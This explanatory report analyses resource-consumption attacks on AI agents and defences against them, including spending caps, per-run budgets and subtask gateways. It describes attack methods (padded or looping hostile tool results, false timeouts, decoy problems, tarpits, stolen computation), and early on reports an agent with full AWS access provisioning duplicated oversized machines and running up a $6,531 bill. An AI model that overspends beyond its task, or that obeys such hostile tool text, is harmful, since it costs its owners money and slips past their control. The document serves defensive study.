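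InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had full access to the AWS account. To scan DN42, a network made up mostly of small rented servers, at 20 gigabits per second, the agent set up five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services. It then applied its set-up file repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole system. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a credit card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

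The size of such a loss depends on how fast the agent spends and how long the owner takes to notice. If the agent runs for d hours at a cost of r dollars an hour, the loss is:

L = r · d

Spread evenly over 24 hours, the DN42 bill comes to $272 an hour. An owner who noticed after 15 minutes would have lost $68. But AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours late. At this rate, an alert could arrive after the agent had spent thousands of dollars.

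The episode was only partly an accident. Once members of DN42's chat channel concluded that the agent was malicious, they quietly agreed to waste its tokens and its owner's cloud resources. Lan Tian describes attempts to run up outgoing AWS traffic, which Amazon charges for, and to trap the agent in a tarpit, a site that keeps automated visitors busy with worthless pages. Members also had the agent calculate how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ private internet addresses. Even at 30 million addresses a second, a full scan would take more than 10²¹ years.

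It is unclear how much these efforts added to the bill. InfoQ describes the oversized and duplicated machines but does not mention the attempts to waste money. The agent had enough authority to cause a large loss on its own, and outsiders who could talk to it tried to increase that loss.

The story also depends almost entirely on Lan Tian's account and what the owner reported. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, points out that the public can't readily check the original request or the later mailing-list message. At the time, one member of the chat channel thought the first message did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam. The account is plausible and detailed, but the exact bill remains the owner's claim.

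### Deliberate attacks in the wild

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or competitor using a hostile tool, skill or web page to run up the bill of somebody else's working agent. The closest case is DN42, whose members tried to waste an agent's resources, but they were reacting to its unwelcome visit, and their effect on the bill is unknown.

InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill alongside a $14,000 charge that clearly resulted from a crime. Attackers took access keys from a server at a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. They spent the $14,000 in a single day, running Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency had used the keys to experiment with a chatbot that it expected to cost less than $100. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, where every model was available by default, so the attackers could call larger models than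 the chatbot used and did not have to manipulate the chatbot. This was theft of computation, like the trade in stolen logins, and it doesn't show that anyone attacks agents by prolonging their work.

Website owners do deploy traps against other automated visitors. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, which target crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies and ignore a site's rules for automated visitors. Iocaine's developer said that serving it to crawlers cost about as much as serving his ordinary website.

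A tarpit could cost an agent's owner more per page than it costs a crawler's owner. A crawler can store a page without passing it to a model, but an agent's owner pays for the page as model input and often pays again at every later turn. An agent that follows links could therefore run up a bill in a trap meant for crawlers. This could be called either an attack or an accident, because the trap's builder intended to waste resources but did not choose the victim.

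### What an accident can prove

An accidental overrun shows that the software can overspend without a safeguard stopping it in time. An attacker then only has to reproduce the trigger, which is easy when outsiders already control it. Any service that an agent calls can return errors until the agent has retried hundreds of times, and anyone can write to an agent that answers its own e-mail. If a single badly encoded image overflows the context, anyone who can send the agent an image may be able to cause the same failure deliberately.

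Other accidents are less useful to an attacker. The DN42 agent's owner gave it full access to an AWS account, so an attacker would have to find another owner who had done the same. Developers have also fixed many of the faults in Khan's catalogue in response to the reports that documented them. Those accidents show that an attack was possible on the old versions.

The frequency of accidents does not show how often attackers try, because accidents depend on how many people use agents and how many faults the software has, while attacks depend on who would gain from them. Accidents and attacks are also hard to tell apart afterwards. A hostile tool that keeps returning errors leaves the same log as a broken one, so a user who finds 500 retries will probably report a bug. The catalogue has no category for attacks, and Khan treats deliberate attacks as a separate problem from the benign overruns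 it documents.

Even a careful search that found no attackers in these cases could not rule out that many of them were attacks. Suppose the 63 overruns were a random sample, and investigators examined each one and found no attacker. If x is the true share of overruns with an attacker they would recognise, the probability of finding none is (1 − x)⁶³. This falls below 5% once x exceeds 4.6%, so they could be fairly confident that recognisable attacks made up less than 4.6% of overruns. But if they could recognise only one attack in ten, attacks of all kinds could still account for up to 46%. The real sample is not random, so it doesn't support even the 46% limit.

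Better evidence would have to come from companies that can compare usage across many customers. A single owner can see that a tool keeps requesting more calls, but a model provider or a skill registry could check whether the same tool raises consumption for hundreds of unrelated owners, and whether its publisher changed it shortly before the increase began.

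## Spending limits enforced outside the model

With a spending limit, an owner can stop an overrun without knowing whether an attacker caused it. The host counts tokens, calls or dollars and ends the run at a set amount, whatever the model writes. The filters and safety judges that researchers tried on hostile tools mostly failed because they examined text that looked harmless.

Zhang and colleagues point out in *Persistent Billable State* that a hostile tool can use up a fixed budget and stop the task.

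No fixed spending limit removes both the risk that an attack inflates the bill and the risk that it makes the task fail. Suppose a task normally costs c and the host ends the run when spending reaches L. An attack that adds less than L − c inflates the bill but lets the task finish. An attack that adds more ends the run, and the owner pays L without getting an answer. If c is 4 cents and L is 10 cents, the attacker has to add 6 cents to make the task fail. Raising L to 50 cents makes failure harder to cause, but the attacker can then waste up to 46 cents on a task that still succeeds.

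### Why monthly caps and billing alerts act too late

Many owners rely on a monthly cap for a team or an API key, the credential that identifies a customer to a model provider. In an article on TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs, Microsoft argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is available only after the run has finished. Billing alerts can also come too late. AWS's alerts use data that can be up to 24 hours old, and the DN42 agent spent $6,531 in about a day.

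Microsoft's argument doesn't hold for some products. Its own comparison includes gateways from LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare, which sit between the host and the provider and can refuse requests once a key or team has used up its budget. Khan also mentions Amazon's Bedrock service, which can revoke access automatically when spending passes a threshold. Even a monthly cap can stop a runaway that lasts long enough. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite an online account of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. If the spending was even, a $1,000 cap checked at every request would have stopped them in under six hours.

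The scope of a monthly cap is a bigger problem, because a gateway counts spending by key and can't identify which requests belong to the same run. If a team has $1,000 left for the month, one runaway agent can use all of it. Every other agent on that key then stops until somebody raises the cap, so the attacker causes a much wider outage as well as a large bill. About 300 runs as expensive as the costliest one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments would have the same effect.

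TokenOps gives each run its own budget and an identifier attached to every call, including calls by sub-agents in other programs. Before each call, a wrapper around the model client compares the run's spending with its budget. When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, the wrapper switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it already has. If the highest possible cost of the next call would exceed the remaining budget, the wrapper lowers the output limit or refuses the call. When the budget runs out, it halts the run until an operator resumes it. Ordinary code, not the model, makes all these decisions.

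Microsoft tries to redirect a run before halting it because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the owner wants to avoid. But a hostile tool that uses up four-fifths of the budget can move the rest of the task to a weaker model.

In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced average spending per run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. The increase may be misleading, because a run without TokenOps could finish its task and still count as a failure if it spent more than the cap. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost control can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

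Telling an agent its budget may be enough to reduce its token use substantially. Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, with and without limits. With limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The limited agents rarely came close to using their budget of 50,000 tokens, so the saving probably came from the other changes. The agents could see how much budget remained, and the host allowed three rounds of revision instead of six.

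### Four limits on one session

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits that the host checks before it puts a tool result into another model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The table applies the moderate settings to the 20-call session from the earlier cost formula example, with a first input of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each. It assumes a price of $1.25 per million input tokens and ignores caching and output.

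| Limit | Moderate setting | Call at which it stops the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 in the session | 9 |
| Growth per turn | More than 10,000 new tokens, or more than 2,000 if that is also over three times the first input | Never |
| Number of calls | 5 consecutive turns with tool calls, 3 tool calls in one turn or 15 in total | 6 |
| Money | $0.10 | 12 |

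The limit on calls acts first, stopping the sixth turn with tool calls when the session has used only 20,000 input tokens at a cost of 2.5 cents. Without that limit, the ninth call would exceed the session limit on prompt size if that limit counts all input sent so far, because the call would raise the total from 44,000 to 54,000 tokens. Spending would pass 10 cents at the twelfth call. The growth limit would never apply, because each call adds only 1,000 tokens to the input.

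This session contains no attack, so the moderate settings would end a legitimate job after a quarter of its calls.

A hostile tool result can trigger the growth limit before the other three. If the first result contains 10,000 surplus tokens, the input grows by 11,000 tokens before the second call, so the host doesn't send that call. The growth limit therefore catches sudden increases well, while the other limits catch attacks that grow slowly or mainly produce output.

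### Recorded attacks and ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. The growth limit caused most of the early stops. In a separate test with one example of each of the six attack variants, removing this limit delayed the stop in five cases, from the second or third turn to between the fourth and sixth. Those five attacks then cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. A direct attack, for instance, cost 15.1 cents instead of 2.2.

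Replays are an easy test because a recorded attack can't adapt to the limits. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built seven sequences, most designed to stay below the growth limit. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, one token below the alarm threshold. The four limits together stopped all seven, and the most expensive cost 10.5 cents.

In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call. The provider's restriction on request size stopped the other two. The checks take a few millionths of a second.

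An attacker who knows the moderate settings can therefore still waste about 10 cents per session. If the agent starts a new session for each of OpenClaw's 48 default daily check-ins, the attack could cost the owner $4.80 a day, so the owner also needs a limit that covers many sessions.

The growth limit alone raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs. Both occurred in sessions with an unusually small first input, which makes normal growth look large. The runs covered 210 scenarios, each tried on five combinations of model and provider, and averaged only about three turns. A simpler rule that refused any input above 20,000 tokens raised no false alarms, but it let attacks reach 26% of their full cost before stopping them. When adjusted to avoid both false alarms, the growth limit stopped attacks at 5% of their full cost.

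The four limits together did much worse on longer work. The moderate limit on calls interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that many calls in a row count against the agent only if the history is also growing suspiciously. This removed all 60 of those interruptions, but the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven workflows.

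### More money for verified progress

To reduce such interruptions, Zhang and colleagues let the spending limit rise as the task progressed. The host first sets the limit at $0.10 and divides the task into ten milestones that ordinary code can check, so the model or a tool can't raise the limit just by claiming progress. The host raises the limit to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which leaves money for the final answer.

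In a test on 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 under this policy and 13 under a fixed $0.10 cap, which stopped nine tasks early. Tool failures accounted for the other two in each group. The average cost per task was 11.3 cents under this policy and 9.9 cents under the fixed cap.

The fixed cap was slightly below what many of the tasks needed, so small differences in cost determined whether they succeeded. Under this cap, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when they ran first, but 9 of 12 succeeded when the same task had already run under the other policy, presumably because the second run made better use of the cache. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the other policy with a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have allowed just as many tasks to succeed. They also switched off the other three limits and included no attacks.

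Checking progress is useful mostly because it can limit losses during an attack. If a tool keeps the agent busy but the agent doesn't reach seven milestones, the owner can't pay much more than $0.10, while a productive run can spend $0.16. The checks offer less protection against a task-preserving attack. For example, a hostile currency converter that eventually returns the correct sum lets the agent reach its milestone, so the host releases the extra money and only the final ceiling of $0.16 limits the loss.

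### Agents that work for hours

These limits are far too low for many current agents. In the Clawdrain experiments, an ordinary OpenClaw request used 54,011 input tokens with DeepSeek and 60,593 with Claude, more than the moderate limit of 50,000 for a whole session. OpenAI's 25-hour coding run used about 13 million tokens. At $1.25 per million tokens and a steady rate of use, even the relaxed spending limit of $0.50 would have stopped it after about 46 minutes.

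Zhang and colleagues do not recommend using their experimental values in other systems. They suggest letting the provider, the company, the developer and the user each set a limit. The tightest limit would apply, so someone lower in this hierarchy could tighten an inherited limit but not loosen it.

A higher spending limit lets an attacker waste more money. If the owner sets the limit at k times the usual cost c, an attacker can waste up to (k − 1)·c before the limit stops the run. With k = 3, that is 20 cents for a 10-cent task and $32 for a $16 coding job. The usual cost of a long job is also hard to predict. In the published coding runs that Kumar and Pandey analysed, the median cost of the longest tenth was seven times that of the shortest tenth.

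The host can limit spending between verified stages as well as in total. Suppose a $16 job has 40 stages and the host allows $1 for each. The job could cost as much as $40, but a loop in any one stage would end after $1 instead of using up the whole budget. This works only if the host can define the stages in advance and check when each one is complete.

### One budget for each subtask

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues built such a defence. Before a run starts, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks and their dependencies. For a flight change, the subtasks might be finding the booking, checking the fare rules and making the change. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add subtasks.

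The host starts the next subtask only after confirming in the business's own records that the previous one is complete. It then replaces the finished subtask's conversation in the model's input with a short list of facts, so padding from one subtask doesn't add to the cost of the next.

Each subtask receives a single budget of tokens:

B = 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q₁)

Here Ŷ is a deliberately high estimate of what a subtask needs, based on ordinary runs of the same model in the same field, and q₁ is the most tokens the first call could use. Retrying or renaming the subtask, or restarting the agent, doesn't renew the budget.

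Every model and tool call passes through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Before a model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted output. A 10,000-token request with an output limit of 16,000 reserves 26,000 tokens. If the model writes only 500, the gateway returns the other 15,500 to the budget. At any moment, the total allowance H for the run satisfies:

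H = spent + reserved + unspent

The gateway refuses any call whose reservation doesn't fit, so the run can't spend more than H. The experiments also limited each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. The gateway limits the size of tool results too.

The host keeps 10% of H in a recovery pool. If a subtask uses up its budget or keeps repeating itself without progress, the host freezes it and starts a fresh conversation from verified facts, leaving out the suspect text. The agent can then try again with tokens from the pool. All subtasks share the pool, nothing refills it, and a run can make at most three recovery attempts.

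### What the subtask budgets achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated customer-service tasks, including airline bookings, retail orders and telephone support. They compared it with an agent that had the same task graph but no certificates of progress, budgets, gateway or recovery. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest level of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change in success rate |
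|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four insertions of 128 KiB of text | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Without an attack, an undefended agent used 179,400 tokens. The large tool result raised consumption fivefold, while the false timeouts raised it by only 22%. Against the repeated insertions, the defence reduced token use but also lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it limited token use under the large tool result to about 186,000, compared with 720,000 without the defence, but success rates fell at the highest level of every attack.

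Without recovery, the budgets would have let the attacker stop most of the tasks. Averaged over all attack levels, recovery raised the defended Qwen agent's completion rate from 21% to 58% under repeated insertions, from 23% to 64% with one large tool result, and from 31% to 55% with false timeouts.

The defence added little overhead when there was no attack. Qwen completed 76% of tasks both with and without the defence, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 83% to 86%, and its token use fell by 1.4%. The overhead varied by field, and Qwen used 9.1% more tokens for telephone support.

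These figures exclude the ordinary runs that the host needs to estimate the budgets. If Qwen ran each of the 354 training tasks once and used as many tokens per task as it did in tests in the same field, preparing the estimates took roughly 80 million tokens. The owner would have to repeat this for each new model and field.

The experiments also didn't test a plain spending cap or a limit on the size of tool results on its own. A size limit might have prevented much of the damage from the 512-kibibyte result. TokenOps, for example, can store an oversized result elsewhere and give the model a reference to it. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving requires the full system.

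The method also assumes that the host can verify progress through a source the attacker doesn't control. An airline database can show whether somebody has changed a flight. A research report has no equivalent record, and a program that passes its tests may still be incomplete. The host must also know the subtasks before the run begins. This is realistic for customer service, but much less so for an agent that plans its work as it builds a design tool.

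### Limits in existing software

Few published tools contain limits of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose. They searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection software, collected up to 30 March 2026. Only 71 (1.9%) contained any visible safeguard from the four families. Of these, 67 had one kind and the other four had two or three. Manual checks of 20 positive and 20 negative results found no errors.

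The search provides little evidence about whether agents have adequate limits, because it covered tools and connection software rather than the hosts that call the models. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that the host should control spending. The developer of a hostile tool would have no reason to make it obey a limit in its own code.

Ye and Tan compared eight major agent frameworks. All eight let developers limit the number of iterations and the running time, and all at least partly support token limits. According to Ye and Tan, none supports a budget in money or provides a rule for dividing a budget among several agents.

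Khan tested five existing controls in a retry loop with a spending cap of two cents. Three were frameworks that limited the number of steps, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Step limits don't measure money, and a control that checks the cost after a call can stop only the next one. In another test, a framework with a step limit spent nearly 14 times the cap of about half a cent.

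The caps in these tests were so small that a single call could make a large difference. One extra call would usually matter little with a budget of several dollars. Khan also set the models to give almost the same output each time, which made the trials nearly identical, so 30 failures out of 30 are much weaker evidence than they appear.

### Budgets shared among several agents

A spending limit that works for one agent can fail when several agents share it. Microsoft found this in a test of TokenOps, where a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs. Each kept its own count, starting from zero, against the full $2 budget, so together they could spend $4. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger. By default, however, each program reads a local copy and updates the ledger after the call, so agents running at the same time could still overspend briefly. A stricter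 setting makes each program read the shared ledger before every call, which takes extra time.

The timing error in Khan's catalogue is a similar fault. A programmer can prevent it with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the shared balance and reserve part of it. Khan's library, *Token Budgets*, makes the mistake harder to write by using Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that only one part of a program owns a value at a time.

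In the library, a budget is such a value. Spending from it uses it up and returns a new budget with the remaining amount. Splitting it for two sub-agents uses it up and returns two smaller budgets. The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it again after splitting it, before the program can run. Khan translated the faulty shared-budget code into Rust in three ways, and none compiled.

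The Rust library enforces the spending limit with ordinary arithmetic, reserving an estimated maximum before each call and refusing the call if the budget is too small. The compiler protects only the bookkeeping. A four-line Python counter with the same estimates also kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 trials. With several agents, a correctly locked Python counter did as well as the Rust library, so the library is useful mainly for catching a missing lock. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue uses Rust, so most developers would need the Python version, which has no compiler check for a missing lock.

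Reserving the maximum can also block calls that would fit within the budget. In Khan's test with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, each call cost 23 units but reserved 31. The locked counter let only one call run, although the budget would have covered two. The Rust version gave each sub-agent 20 units and refused all three. With a budget of 100 units, it gave each about 33, and all three finished after spending 69 in total. The library's default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost. Better estimates reduce this to about twice the cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens almost eliminates the excess but delays each call by roughly one to two seconds.

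Ye and Tan state the general rule for shared budgets as a conservation law. If c_j is the amount that agent j uses and B is the total budget, then:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n ≤ B

An agent that delegates work can divide its budget among other agents, but their shares can't add up to more than it has. This rule applies at every level, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total budget. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning unused money to a common pool when an agent finishes.

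Ye and Tan report that in 50 trials of a three-agent research team, the agents' shares of the token budget never added up to more than the team's total. Yet in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the host stopped it. They explain that the exact token count for a call is available to the host only after the call returns. If the host checks only past use, and n agents make calls at the same time that can each use up to m tokens, the team can exceed its total by nearly n·m tokens.

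Reserving the maximum beforehand closes this gap only if the provider enforces the maximum. Khan warns that some reasoning models can incur charges for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit the caller sets, and recommends the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models. The guarantee in *Bounded Autonomy* depends on the same condition. If a call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved, the gateway can end the run, but the owner still pays for that call.

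## What the cases share, and whether they form a separate class of threat

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives a measure that stops the case or limits the damage.

| Case | Where it enters | What it uses up | Who pays | Is the task done? | Does data leak? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy problem, *OverThink* | Web page or document | Reasoning tokens | Company running the application | Usually | No | Paraphrasing the retrieved text |
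| Staged currency converter, Zhou and colleagues | Tool description and replies | Output tokens | Agent's owner | Usually | No | Token cap |
| Looping tools, Lee and colleagues | Tool descriptions and replies | Input and output tokens | Agent's owner | Depends on the task | No | Turn limit |
| Padded results, Zhang and colleagues | Tool result | Repeated input tokens | Agent's owner | Yes, in short controlled runs | No | Limits on growth and spending |
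| Oversized downloads, *Autonomy Comes with Costs* | User's request | Disk or memory | Operator and other users | No | No | Size limits, deletion of old files |
| Unfinished status check, Yu and colleagues | Customer's request and tool | Tool calls and tokens | Vendor | Yes, except the confirmation | No | Turn limit, charging by use |
| Stolen computation, *LeechHijack* | Tool result | Tokens for the attacker's questions | Agent's owner | Usually | No user data | Review of the run, removal of the tool |
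| Stolen login | Password or key | Tokens and credits | Account's owner | Does not apply | Yes, the login | Revoking the login |
| False warning, Steinberg and Gal | Speech transcript | Working time | Robot's owner | No | No | Separate evidence, such as a sensor |
| Blocking message, *CORBA* | Another agent's message | Turns | Agents' owner | No | No | Turn limit |
| Retry loop, Khan | Software fault | Tokens | Agent's owner | Varies | No | Cap checked before each call |
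| Oversized cloud rental, DN42 | Owner's request | Rented machines | Agent's owner | Unclear | No | Narrower permissions |

Only the stolen login gives the attacker secret information. The cases vary much more in whether the user's task succeeds, so the group can't be defined by the agent giving a correct answer, though correct answers make several of the attacks hard to notice. In most cases, a limit on resource use, enforced by software outside the model, would reduce the loss. It wouldn't help a robot that has already stopped, and it would do little against a thief whose use stays within the normal range.

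### Why the published factors cannot be ranked

The best-known amplification factors range from 16 to 14,293, but they measure different resources against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The last column below prices every row at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no cache discount.

| Factor | What the study counted | What it divided by | Amount under attack | Extra cost |
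|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,293× | Input tokens in a whole run | Input of that run's first call | Roughly 2 to 3.5 million (estimate) | $2.50 to $4.40 |
| 658× | Output tokens | The same requests with the harmless tool | 57,255 | $0.57 |
| 142× | Input and output tokens | The same problems without the hostile tools | 6.5 million | At least $8 |
| 94× | Requests to simulated apps | An ordinary run of the task | 2,722.5 | Unknown |
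| 16× | Input tokens | A typical request to the agent | 218,697 | $0.27 |

The attack with a factor of 142 costs about 14 times as much as the one with a factor of 658. The ranking by cost also depends on caching. If all the input in these runs were billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the 14,293-fold run would cost 25 to 44 cents, less than the 658-fold run.

Within a single experiment, the size of the increase also depends on which resource is measured. The looping tools raised GLM-4.6's token use 101-fold but its running time only 10-fold, while they raised DeepSeek-V3.2's token use 5.5-fold and its running time 7.1-fold.

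The method of averaging can matter as much. Lee and colleagues define their factor as the average of the ratios for individual problems, but their published figures for Qwen-Code match the ratio of the average totals. Suppose an attack raises one task from 10 tokens to 1,000 and another from 1,000 to 2,000. The ratios, 100 and 2, average 51, but total use rises only from 1,010 to 3,000, a factor of about 3. On a single programming problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens, so a report of the same experiment could have led with either 101 or 971.

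Another test by Yu and colleagues shows how the time limit and the length of an ordinary run can determine the slowdown factor. They measured running time on a command-line task from a test set called Terminal-Bench. Under attack, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Sonnet all ran until they reached the 1,200-second limit. Their slowdown factors were 52, 39 and 53, and differed only because their ordinary runs took 23, 30 and 22 seconds. Doubling the time limit could have doubled all three factors without any change to the attack.

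Factors are easier to compare when one team runs several attacks on the same tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, a decoy problem adapted from *OverThink* raised Llama 3.3's output on ToolBench from 260 tokens to 389, while the hostile tool raised it to 81,830. GLM-4.5-Air produced 12,580 tokens with the decoy and 63,694 with the tool. The tool therefore led to about 210 times as many tokens as the decoy on Llama 3.3, but only about 5 times as many on GLM-4.5-Air.

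Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison with LoopTrap, an earlier attack that interferes with an agent's judgement of whether it has finished. When the task was to create a channel and post a message, both attacks drove Qwen to 40 calls, the most the host allowed, so that result doesn't show which was stronger. On Sonnet, their attack increased calls 9.25-fold and LoopTrap 2.5-fold. Researchers who adapt a rival's attack to their own set-up may weaken it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

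The reported factor can also change between versions of a paper. Zhang and colleagues cite a 6- to 7-fold increase for the hostile OpenClaw skill in *Clawdrain*, but a later revision of *Clawdrain* reports an increase of up to 16.4-fold.

They also cite a review of benchmarks that asks researchers to report tokens, waiting time, cost, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. A comparable report would therefore contain:

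- runs of the same task on the same host, both without the hostile component and with a harmless version of it;
- the amounts of new input, cached input, output, tool calls, running time and machine resources, with dated prices;
- every limit in force and the share of runs that reached it;
- the full range of results over repeated runs, including failed attacks;
- the task's success rate with and without the attack;
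- the attacker's own costs and the victim's spare capacity.

These figures make it possible to calculate the extra cost of an attack. If a_k is the amount of resource k used under attack, b_k the amount used in the matched ordinary run, and r_k its price, then:

extra cost = r₁(a₁ − b₁) + r₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + r_n(a_n − b_n)

An owner can find the total loss over many sessions by adding up the extra costs, but not by adding up ratios. Harm that money doesn't measure well, such as an hour without a working robot, needs a separate entry.

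### The case for a separate class

Security software usually looks for a forbidden event, such as a secret leaving the system or an unauthorised change to a file. A consumption attack, such as the truthful status tool of Yu and colleagues, may contain no such event. Five industrial scanners flagged none of the 22 such tools the researchers tested, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged six. The safety judges that Zhou and colleagues tried also missed nearly all the attacked runs.

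However, many consumption attacks leave visible signs. In the same study, source-code review and a research detector called Connor caught all four tools from two earlier attacks, LoopTrap and A2M. Looping tools also ruined many answers on programming exercises, which a user would notice. The argument therefore applies to the best-disguised attacks but can't justify a class that includes all the cases in the table.

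Another argument is that the harm builds up through repetition, whereas a stolen password does its damage in one step. A wasteful tool call may be harmless until an agent has repeated it a hundred times. With a limit of 5 cents per call, 200 calls can cost $10 without any call exceeding the limit, so only a program that keeps a running total can detect the problem.

Running totals matter in other areas of security too. An employee who is allowed to look up any single customer record can copy a whole database one record at a time, and security teams set thresholds to catch this. They do the same for fraud carried out through many small payments. Cumulative harms need a check on the total, but that doesn't make them a separate class of threat.

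A stronger argument for treating these attacks as a separate class is that they need a different defence. Defences against prompt injection depend on recognising hostile text, so they have no reason to reject a truthful status report, whereas a spending limit works whether or not the text is hostile. Zhang and colleagues describe the two kinds of defence as complementary, because one governs what the agent is led to do and the other governs what the owner pays for. An owner who defends only against prompt injection has no protection against an expensive run that breaks no rule.

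Finally, a defender can't always respond by stopping the agent. Shutting it down after a leak interrupts its work but prevents further leaks. When the attacker wants the interruption, shutting the agent down completes the attack, which is why an attacker can also use any spending limit to make a task fail. Attacks on confidentiality don't have this problem, but it isn't new. A website that locks an account after five wrong passwords lets anyone lock out the account's owner. Security engineers already accept that availability and confidentiality need different defences, so this difference doesn't show that agents need a new category of threat.

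### The case against

The most direct objection is that these attacks use familiar entry points. An attacker who can put text into a tool description can use it to waste tokens or to steal data. Lee and colleagues mention a malicious MCP package on npm, a public software registry, and a demonstration in which altered tool descriptions alone extracted private WhatsApp conversations. MITRE, a US research non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Agentic Resource Consumption* lists prompt injection and poisoned tool data as the entry points. If owners installed only trustworthy tools and agents ignored instructions from untrusted sources, most of the attacks in the table would fail, whatever the attacker wanted.

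But a shared entry point doesn't make two harms the same. An e-mail attachment can install a program that spies on a company or one that encrypts its files, and backups protect only against the second. The objection also leaves out cases with no hostile text. The customer in the OverServe attack makes a request that customers are entitled to make, and a retry loop can start without an attacker. Knowing the entry point shows how to prevent many consumption attacks, but not how to contain one that has already begun.

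Cloud engineers could object that these attacks are not a separate class, because they have dealt with denial of service, denial of wallet and quotas for years. The standard advice for language models supports this objection. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limits on input size, request rates, running time and queued actions, all of which were common before agents existed.

A quota for agents has to count more than requests. A limit of ten requests a minute stops a customer who sends a thousand, but not one who sends a single request that leads to 200 tool calls. In a hostile-tool attack, the attacker sends the victim no requests, and the honest user stays far below any request limit. The host therefore has to count the work done inside each run, including work by sub-agents. This substantially changes where engineers measure use, but the defense is still a quota. The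 objection therefore shows that the harm is not new, but not that existing quotas are enough.

The third objection is that most recorded losses are accidents. None of Khan's 63 confirmed overruns is a documented attack. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study that found circular, token-consuming exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks. Lee and colleagues saw models enter long loops on very hard programming problems even without hostile tools, and chose easier problems to keep these loops from distorting their results. This suggests that overspending is mainly a reliability problem, which engineers should fix like other bugs.

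But a harm can be both a reliability problem and a security problem. A company can expose its customers' data by setting the wrong permission on a storage folder, yet data theft is still a security threat. A harm belongs in that category if an attacker could cause it deliberately, and the experiments show that an attacker could cause this one. The accidents are more useful for deciding which defenses to prioritize. An owner who has never been attacked still has good reason to set a spending limit, but may have much less reason to pay for a detector of hostile tools.

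The last objection is that a security team with limited time should deal with stolen logins first, because they have cost their owners thousands of dollars, while the median attacked run in Zhang and colleagues' experiments cost about 72 cents.

Small losses can add up if the attack repeats. If 1,000 owners install the same hostile tool and each loses 72 cents at every one of 48 daily check-ins, their combined loss is about $34,600 a day. This figure assumes that every check-in uses the tool, no limit intervenes and nobody looks at a bill, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. No such campaign has been confirmed. The objection is a sound reason to rank the threat below stolen credentials for now, but it doesn't help much in classifying the threat, because the size of a loss doesn't determine its kind.

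### Three cases that test both sides

Stolen computation is hard to classify if the class is defined by what the owner loses. In *LeechHijack*, the owner pays for tokens that the task didn't need, just as with a hostile currency converter, but the attacker has a different aim and a different defence works. A limit of twice the usual number of tokens would let through five stolen answers per request, because a stolen answer uses on average less than a fifth of the tokens of an ordinary request. The owner needs to know whose question the agent is answering. That is a matter of authorisation, which is closer to integrity.

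MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, the ATLAS entry that contains *Agentic Resource Consumption*, makes this distinction by the attacker's purpose. It separates attacks meant to cause the victim financial harm from "resource hijacking", in which the attacker uses the victim's resources for other ends. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to a log, where a question unrelated to the agent's task could be an attempt to use the agent for free or to waste the victim's money. To tell which, an investigator would have to find out whether anyone collected the answer.

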